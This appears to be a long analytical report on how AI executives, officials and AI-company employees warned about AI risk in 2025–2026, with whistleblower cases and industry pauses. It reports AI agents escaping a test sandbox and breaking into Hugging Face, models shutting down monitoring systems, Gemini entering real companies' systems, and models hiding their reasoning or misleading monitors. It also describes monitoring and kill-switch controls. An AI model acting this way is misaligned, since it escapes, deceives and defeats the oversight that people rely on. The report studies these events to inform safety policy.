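The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of three leading operators had therefore publicly warned about their own product, but only in general terms and without promising any particular action.

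Critics called the warnings science fiction, marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. In October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". Ng said that month that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software.

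Amodei now partly agrees with the sceptics of 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is close to Ng's about Mars, except that Amodei believes his own no longer holds.

### Fear-mongering, political money and subpoenas

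In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, points out that this appeal called for binding rules, unlike the earlier ones.

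By then David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, was also making the charge of exaggeration. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports Sacks, collects his remarks. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that Amodei kept seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He agreed that loss of control was worth worrying about, but he saw no evidence for this level of alarm and suspected an agenda.

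In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a talk titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, Clark argued that he was frightened because he was optimistic about how far the technology could advance. Later that month Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company wanted rules too expensive for its smaller rivals.

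The industry also prepared for the 2026 elections. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, and Meta set up its own funds. They modeled these funds on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that there was little evidence Fairshake had swung elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

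OpenAI sent subpoenas to some of its critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small non-profit that had supported a California law on AI safety, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit with Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its opponents. Transformer reported that the company had subpoenaed more non-profits than was first known.

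A subpoena is much milder than the criminal charge against Tina Merlin, and a company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is paying its critics. But OpenAI also asked Calvin for messages about the California law, which went well beyond that question. Complying with a subpoena is expensive for a small group, and others may keep quiet to avoid receiving one.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei was dismissive of people more worried about AI than he was, complaining of voices using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack meant to lower the status of anyone much more concerned than Amodei.

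By September Amodei had moved closer to their position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, Amodei (2026) wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Another was the July attack on the software company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

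Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and they might need governments' help to do so. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

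Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk preferred that companies let competitors test their models before release. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

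Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports Zuckerberg's view that trust and alignment would soon set one company's models apart from another's. He added that companies faced "significant liability if their models cause harm", and that Meta had delayed its own Muse models over safety and security without any campaign. Huang called speed versus safety "a false choice". He advised companies to run as fast as they could, and to stop if they felt a product or the company itself was out of control.

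Huang later put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). His advice to stop when out of control still assumes that a company will notice in time that it has lost control, but the staff at Three Mile Island did not notice for more than two hours. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly because a company may be a poor judge of its own condition.

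### Trump's answer and the White House accord

On Sunday 13 September, a reporter asked Trump about the calls for a slowdown. He answered that there were "a lot of very negative forces that are bringing it up" and that they were raising "things that won't happen" (Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA y prioriza la competencia* reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but put competition with China first.

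The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrails AI needed were a strong president and the government's existing powers. He said Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* reports. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) suggested that Amodei must be "the most annoying CEO in the country".

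Trump also phoned Huang that day while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and several hundred people heard Trump say that robots would not take over the world. Huang replied that Trump was right. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, which describes the call, notes that Nvidia profits directly from the building of more data centres.

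Sacks, who had left government by then, told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This was a personal attack, but it raised a fair question. People far more worried about AI than Sacks also ask Anthropic why it is building something it may not be able to control. Amodei answers that others would build the technology anyway, and that a careful company in the lead can get the others to adopt better practices.

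On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He still conceded more than his posts had suggested, since the agreement concerns dangers he had said would not happen. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang pressed Amodei there over his warnings and led the push for the name "super intelligence".

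### Common limits and a speed limit

The accord set no limit on how capable a model could become. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He warned that AI might, as soon as 2027, speed up its own development faster than monitoring could improve.

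Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a long text. Pachocki puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a value of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between two.

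This warning is more precise than the statement of 2023, but companies could not yet use the figures as a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −log p adds up to 100 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.77, and a limit of 0.8 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided the companies also agreed on the text.

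The measure also misses what companies do after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected little of the progress between them. Pachocki proposed using other measurements too, but did not name a first limit or a date. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". In *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Infobae found no agreement or public reply from other laboratories by the next day.

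On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Under it, regulators could block a model that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.

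Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

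Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

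Most of the opponents of pacing combined an attack on motive with a reply to the claim.

| Who | Attack on motive | Reply to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | "Negative forces"; a "SICK conspiracy" | It won't happen; China would gain |
| Sacks | An agenda; regulatory capture | Too little evidence; China would race ahead |
| Huang | None in his public replies | No scientific basis; companies can stop themselves |
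| Zuckerberg | None | Competition and liability already reward safety |
| Le Pogam | Large companies would write the rules | The regulator could fail |

### The commercial motive

Anthropic stands to gain from some of what it proposes. A company near the front of the field loses less from a common slowdown than one trying to catch up, and large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. The timing also invited suspicion, because Anthropic had confidentially filed initial paperwork for a public share offering before the September essay appeared, and it listed its shares in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the share price was up about 8 per cent in early trading after the second essay. Investors evidently did not expect the proposals to ruin the company, but early trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence of anything more.

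In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, proposed a better test in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He said that a company that has the best model and claims to want a slowdown should stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Its 14-day rule in November only partly met Howard's test, since Amodei thinks the law should require at least four times as long.

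There is also evidence that the warnings are not merely self-serving. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before he had Anthropic to promote. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that his proposed law would cover only the leading companies, leave states free to be stricter and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. A company trying mainly to burden its small rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. Losing six weeks matters in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also gave up some advantage when Pachocki published its perplexity figures, because they showed competitors where it stood.

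A claim that one's product could end the world may frighten customers or impress them, so it is hard to say whether executives gain or lose by making it. Their opponents, most plainly Nvidia, have interests too. Many people who give the warning sell no AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the dangers. Suspicion of Amodei is a good reason to check his claims about Anthropic's conduct and to read his draft law closely. But suspicion has little bearing on evidence that other people can examine, as with Zhores Medvedev's report of the Kyshtym explosion.

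### Evidence and mechanism

Sacks and Huang both say the evidence is missing. Bert Dunn's memo described a valve and Roger Boisjoly's a rubber ring, both existing parts that people could inspect, but nobody can inspect an AI system that does not exist yet. There are also no earlier cases from which to calculate a probability. Someone who warns of a catastrophe can keep postponing its predicted date and never have to admit a mistake.

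Amodei made his forecast easier to refute by naming a capability and a period, March to September 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm of AI agents "could" be capable of taking over the internet, so the absence of a takeover in that period would not prove him wrong. Evaluators could test the forecast more directly by having agents try to take over a sealed copy of a network. Huang's claim of zero risk is harder to defend than Amodei's forecast, because no amount of evidence could support an estimate of exactly zero. Even NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 rather than zero.

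A sceptic may also accept that every reported incident happened but doubt that such incidents lead to a loss of control. On this view, agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests were trying to score well in a badly secured environment, and better security would have stopped them. Google said that its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test after unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Google said that Gemini stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, and did not consider the model's behaviour misalignment.

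Those who issue the warnings reply that the same failure would do much more damage in a more capable system. Better security would help, but companies may neglect it, as staff at Mayak neglected the cooling of their waste tank. The argument about self-improvement is weaker because it depends on a trend continuing. Amodei concedes that today's models cannot build a successor without people, and says only that they may be able to soon.

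### The cost of waiting

Amodei makes the case against delay better than most of his critics do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slower AI development delays a cure by a year, the people it would have saved in that year die.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 600,000 deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 13,700 to save as many lives as were lost. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 270. Many people who take the danger seriously would expect a well-used year to achieve that, but someone who puts the risk near Huang's figure would not. If companies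 spent the year using the same methods more slowly, just as many people would die because of the delay, but the risk would fall very little.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, thinks slower, smoother AI development may lead to faster progress overall if it prevents an accident that would turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island helped to do with nuclear power. Companies could also keep selling and applying their existing models during the slowdown.

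### China and other rivals

Sacks said of China, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." This is the most difficult objection for Amodei because of his own figures. He says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he would like an extra year or two, which the American lead alone would usually not provide.

He would therefore restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft and copying. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies draw on American models, which would be less capable. China's government has little reason to cooperate on those terms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that China's Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to curb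 the country's development and called for cooperation, while the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the lead provides, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He addresses the shortage of time more honestly than Amodei does, but his plan depends on an agreement that neither government has offered.

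The same problem exists among the American companies. Hassabis supported Amodei in September, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

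## Warnings from inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies use new models months before the public does, so they can warn about existing systems as well as future ones. In 2026 at least two told OpenAI's executives about a specific gap in the company's safeguards, and an accident followed. Much of the evidence about such warnings comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how typical their views are.

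### The departures of 2024 and the right to warn

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists others who left that year, including John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, and Lilian Weng, who led safety. Both later joined rival AI companies, so not every departure was a protest.

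OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained that its security would not keep out foreign governments. The company said he had leaked internal secrets and that the dismissal had nothing to do with his criticism. He called it politically motivated. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, citing the New York Times, reports that a hacker had earlier got into a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees and board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI.

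Journalists then discovered that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused anyway. After this became public, Altman apologised, and the company said it would drop the terms and release former employees from their promises.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar people from criticising the company over risks, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough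 because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and few laws covered the risks they were worried about.

A California law known as SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on their reports. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. These laws help protect people who give warnings, but do not require companies to act on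 them.

### Two employees' emails

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the exchange in the New York Times at the end of September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*.

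The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The statement that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, whom the article does not name. The article paraphrases the executives' answer, so they may have given fuller reasons. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

Two employees told the reporters that colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly. According to the full article in DT Next, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".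 In the reply the Times printed, he did not dispute the exchange.

Some outsiders with a similar experience did give their names. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting the flaw. His first reply was a mild case of discrediting the source, but the company accepted the warning.

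### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and was running the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped, communicated with one another and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them in the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated, about 700 of which took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

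When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI employees found the clues in the company's logs over the following weekend, after Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

OpenAI had seen precursors to the incident. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* summarises the report the company published in August. By 26 May, models under test had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. At the start of July, agents used an internal service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation and locked the service down without understanding what was happening. The company conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

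An unnamed OpenAI employee told Time that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. Reuters, also citing unnamed people, reported that models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI had come to treat escapes as a maintenance problem, much as NASA had treated foam strikes on the shuttle.

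### Would monitoring have prevented it?

The two employees were right that monitoring was missing. On 29 October OpenAI acknowledged that the incident had begun in evaluations where its monitors for misbehaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company had since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

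A real escape on 20 September shows how long people might take to act on an alert. An agent in a training run got past its restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At that speed, they would have stopped the July agents about three hours after the escape, with more than a day to spare.

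Monitoring would plausibly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though not the escape. The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI ran it and nobody independent has published a check. OpenAI's engineers had also studied the incident before they tested the monitors on it, so a monitoring system built in the spring might have missed more. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who saw models reach the internet in May had in effect received such an alert.

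OpenAI addressed that problem in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new procedure, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas Boisjoly and his colleagues had to prove that *Challenger* should not fly. The 2.5 hours in September suggest that the company was not yet meeting that standard.

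The same monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Executives who were weighing costs therefore had more reason to put it off than the ferry managers had to refuse indicator lights. They may also have trusted the test environment to stay secure, since OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards on that assumption. The published accounts do not show which reason applied, how many other internal complaints the executives received that spring, or how many of those were mistaken.

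### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI did much more after the attack than it had after the emails. Anthropic also held back several times in 2026, partly because its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The main steps were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of its Mythos model | It gave some companies access for cyber defence |
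| August (announced on the 18th) | OpenAI | One kind of training for models due for release | It resumed after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | It started the run on 28 August |
| August (announced on the 31st) | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | It resumed with two more layers of isolation |
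| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It cited the decision in November as an example of its caution |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | It planned a delay of at least six weeks |

The August pauses applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It ran smaller experiments throughout and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fortune (2026) noted in September that both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

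At a staff meeting in September, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributes this to Bloomberg. Later that month, OpenAI paused on its own for 11 days.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the company acting on its own researchers' concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. In the spring, by the Times's account, OpenAI had put its release schedule ahead of a warning about testing. It delayed Astra in September only after a public accident had made the consequences of ignoring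 a warning much worse.

On 18 November OpenAI described its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said it was pausing training or holding back models when it needed more time to meet its standards, and that this slowed its releases. It now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training and a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before release. It also thought responsible developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

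These measures do much more than partly fix one gap, but almost all accounts of what stopped, and for how long, come from the companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt it competitively and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. That uncertainty helps explain why the pauses lasted days or weeks.

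Withholding a model from release also removes only part of the danger. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic would rarely have such a lead, because the top American laboratories are so evenly matched.

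A reasonable argument for dropping the pledge is that if one company stops and the others do not, the most careful developer may fall behind without making anyone safer. But a pledge is most useful when it is hard to keep, and competitors were always likely to be close behind when the time came. By dropping it, Anthropic shifted the burden of proof from those who want to continue, who previously had to show that the safeguards were adequate, to those who want the company to stop.

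Anthropic still held back without the pledge. Six weeks later, it decided that Mythos was too powerful to release to the public because the model had found thousands of unrepaired flaws in common software (Semafor, *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release*, 2026). Anthropic also says that it delayed training in November without an incident forcing it to. Both decisions involved real sacrifices, but the company chose their timing and length. Neither shows what it would do if safety required a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders.

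### A letter and several resignations

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies (more than 1,300, according to a later Fortune report) signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. None of the employees in the earlier cases had their operator's help in writing a warning. Executives could support this one easily because the signatories asked governments to act and did not require any company to stop first.

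In February, a researcher at Anthropic and another at OpenAI resigned in the same week, and the OpenAI researcher cited ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press but expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct.

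Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues said in private, and Hubinger supported him while still working at Anthropic. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested, so money was probably not his motive. Insiders have less of an advantage in predicting extinction, because it depends on systems that nobody has built. Coxon also did not name a defect that Anthropic could repair. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he asked other employees to rethink their work, a request that a company can hardly adopt as a safety measure.

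David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned after more than three years. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He thought this was too dangerous for systems that could act on their own. He wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from nuclear power and aviation and to build in layers of redundancy.

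Financial Express quotes OpenAI as replying that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses when necessary. In July, the company had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Robinson's. It had paused and then restored employees' access to a model that had behaved badly on long tasks, and it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Some failures appear only in use, and a small internal release is a sensible place to find them. Robinson's objection is strongest where the first failure could be irreversible.

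OpenAI was already using the same industries as a standard. On 29 September it called safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, an "aspirational north star". But it said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities emerge unpredictably (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Robinson partly agrees, since he also called for "new science" to control autonomous systems, but he and OpenAI disagree about how fast to go until that science exists.

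Robinson also cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. OpenAI could repair this defect, and by November it said a central control could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of culture, but said the company moved too fast for that to be possible.

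### A dismissal suit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Musk's company xAI in 2024, says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. He sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the complaint. Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and his supervisor, rejected safety measures for the chatbot Grok that Musk himself expected. He says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

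No court has tested these allegations in those proceedings, and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

He was dismissed before SB 53 took effect. According to the complaint, he had warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. That wording may reflect the problem the 2024 letter described, since an employee who warns of lawbreaking has a stronger claim than one who warns only of danger.

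### Unnamed employees and unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control during some tests.

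Some sources thought researchers could still solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply disputed the central claim. Anthropic had also listed existential risks to humanity among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies tend to list every risk that investors might later sue over in a prospectus, so the listing is weaker evidence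 of what executives believe than it sounds.

Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it was probably not reporting one employee's grievance. But they are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. Their claims also differ in strength. Employees could observe and document models giving misleading explanations, and the companies could let outside evaluators check this. One researcher's claim that smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" is a forecast, even if a well-informed one. After the report, Greg Casar, the congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful to control, said that Americans should hear directly from these employees. Testimony under oath would be better evidence than anonymous quotations.

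### How many employees stay silent

A widely repeated figure suggests that most warnings are never raised. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about safety. Of those, 42 per cent said they feared an industry blacklist and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares.

The 82 per cent figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency and is weak evidence. The question covered "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would be counted with those who stayed silent about safety. "AI workers" could also include many people far from the leading laboratories. Without knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them, readers cannot tell how well the figure describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

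AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI employees, designed a more careful survey, which Coventry University's ethics board approved. Respondents are anonymous and don't have to name their employer. That should make them more candid, but it will also make it harder to tell which companies' employees are afraid to speak.

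## What the cases share and where AI differs

Surveys may eventually show how many warnings AI workers withhold. In each of the ten cases below, counting the two airliners as one, someone did give a warning.

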